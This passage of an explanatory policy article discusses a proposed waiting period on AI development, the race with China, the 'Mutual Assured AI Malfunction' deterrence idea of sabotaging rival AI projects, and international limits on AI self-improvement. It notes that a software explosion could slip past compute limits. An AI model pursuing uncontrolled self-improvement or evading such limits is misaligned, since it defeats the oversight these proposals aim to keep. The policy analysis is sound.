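A national law would solve the problem of domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose the lead is nine months, a 75-day wait slows American progress to 44% of its former speed, and Chinese companies advance at that former speed. The lead would disappear in about 16 months. With a 14-day wait, it would last about four years.

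These figures probably exaggerate the loss. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, and they gain something from copying American methods and models, so slowing the leader would also slow them down. Older American models would keep working during each wait. But the calculation shows why Amodei combines his speed limit with stricter export controls on chips and better protection for model weights. It also gives people who think any lead is vital a reason to refuse the longer wait unless China accepts one too.

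*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of attack by rivals might restrain states as a treaty would. If one state appeared to be close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would try to stop it. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and might eventually bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate the others. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and describes fully automated AI research as one of the most destabilising things a state could start.

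The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded. Its leaders would need their own trigger for sabotage, based on what their spies could learn about research that even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, found hard to interpret. Deterrence would fail if they set the trigger too late, and they might start a war over a project that was never going to work if they set it too early. Sabotage would also do little good if the weights and methods had already been copied elsewhere.

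Making triggers public could reduce both dangers, since each side would know what the other intended to treat as a threat. The United States and China took a much smaller step in September 2026, when they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. A hotline helps after an incident, but it doesn't stop either country from using a new model to build the next one.

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of international agreement, which NDTV Profit lists from easiest to hardest: forbidding especially dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons; requiring safety assessments before release; limiting AI's ability to improve itself; and restricting the overall pace of development. The waiting period belongs to the third level, and checking it abroad would be much harder than checking it at home. Inspectors would have to know what a model was doing inside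 a foreign company, and neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access of an employee. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use would be easier, so an international limit might have to rely on training compute, although a software explosion could happen without crossing that limit.
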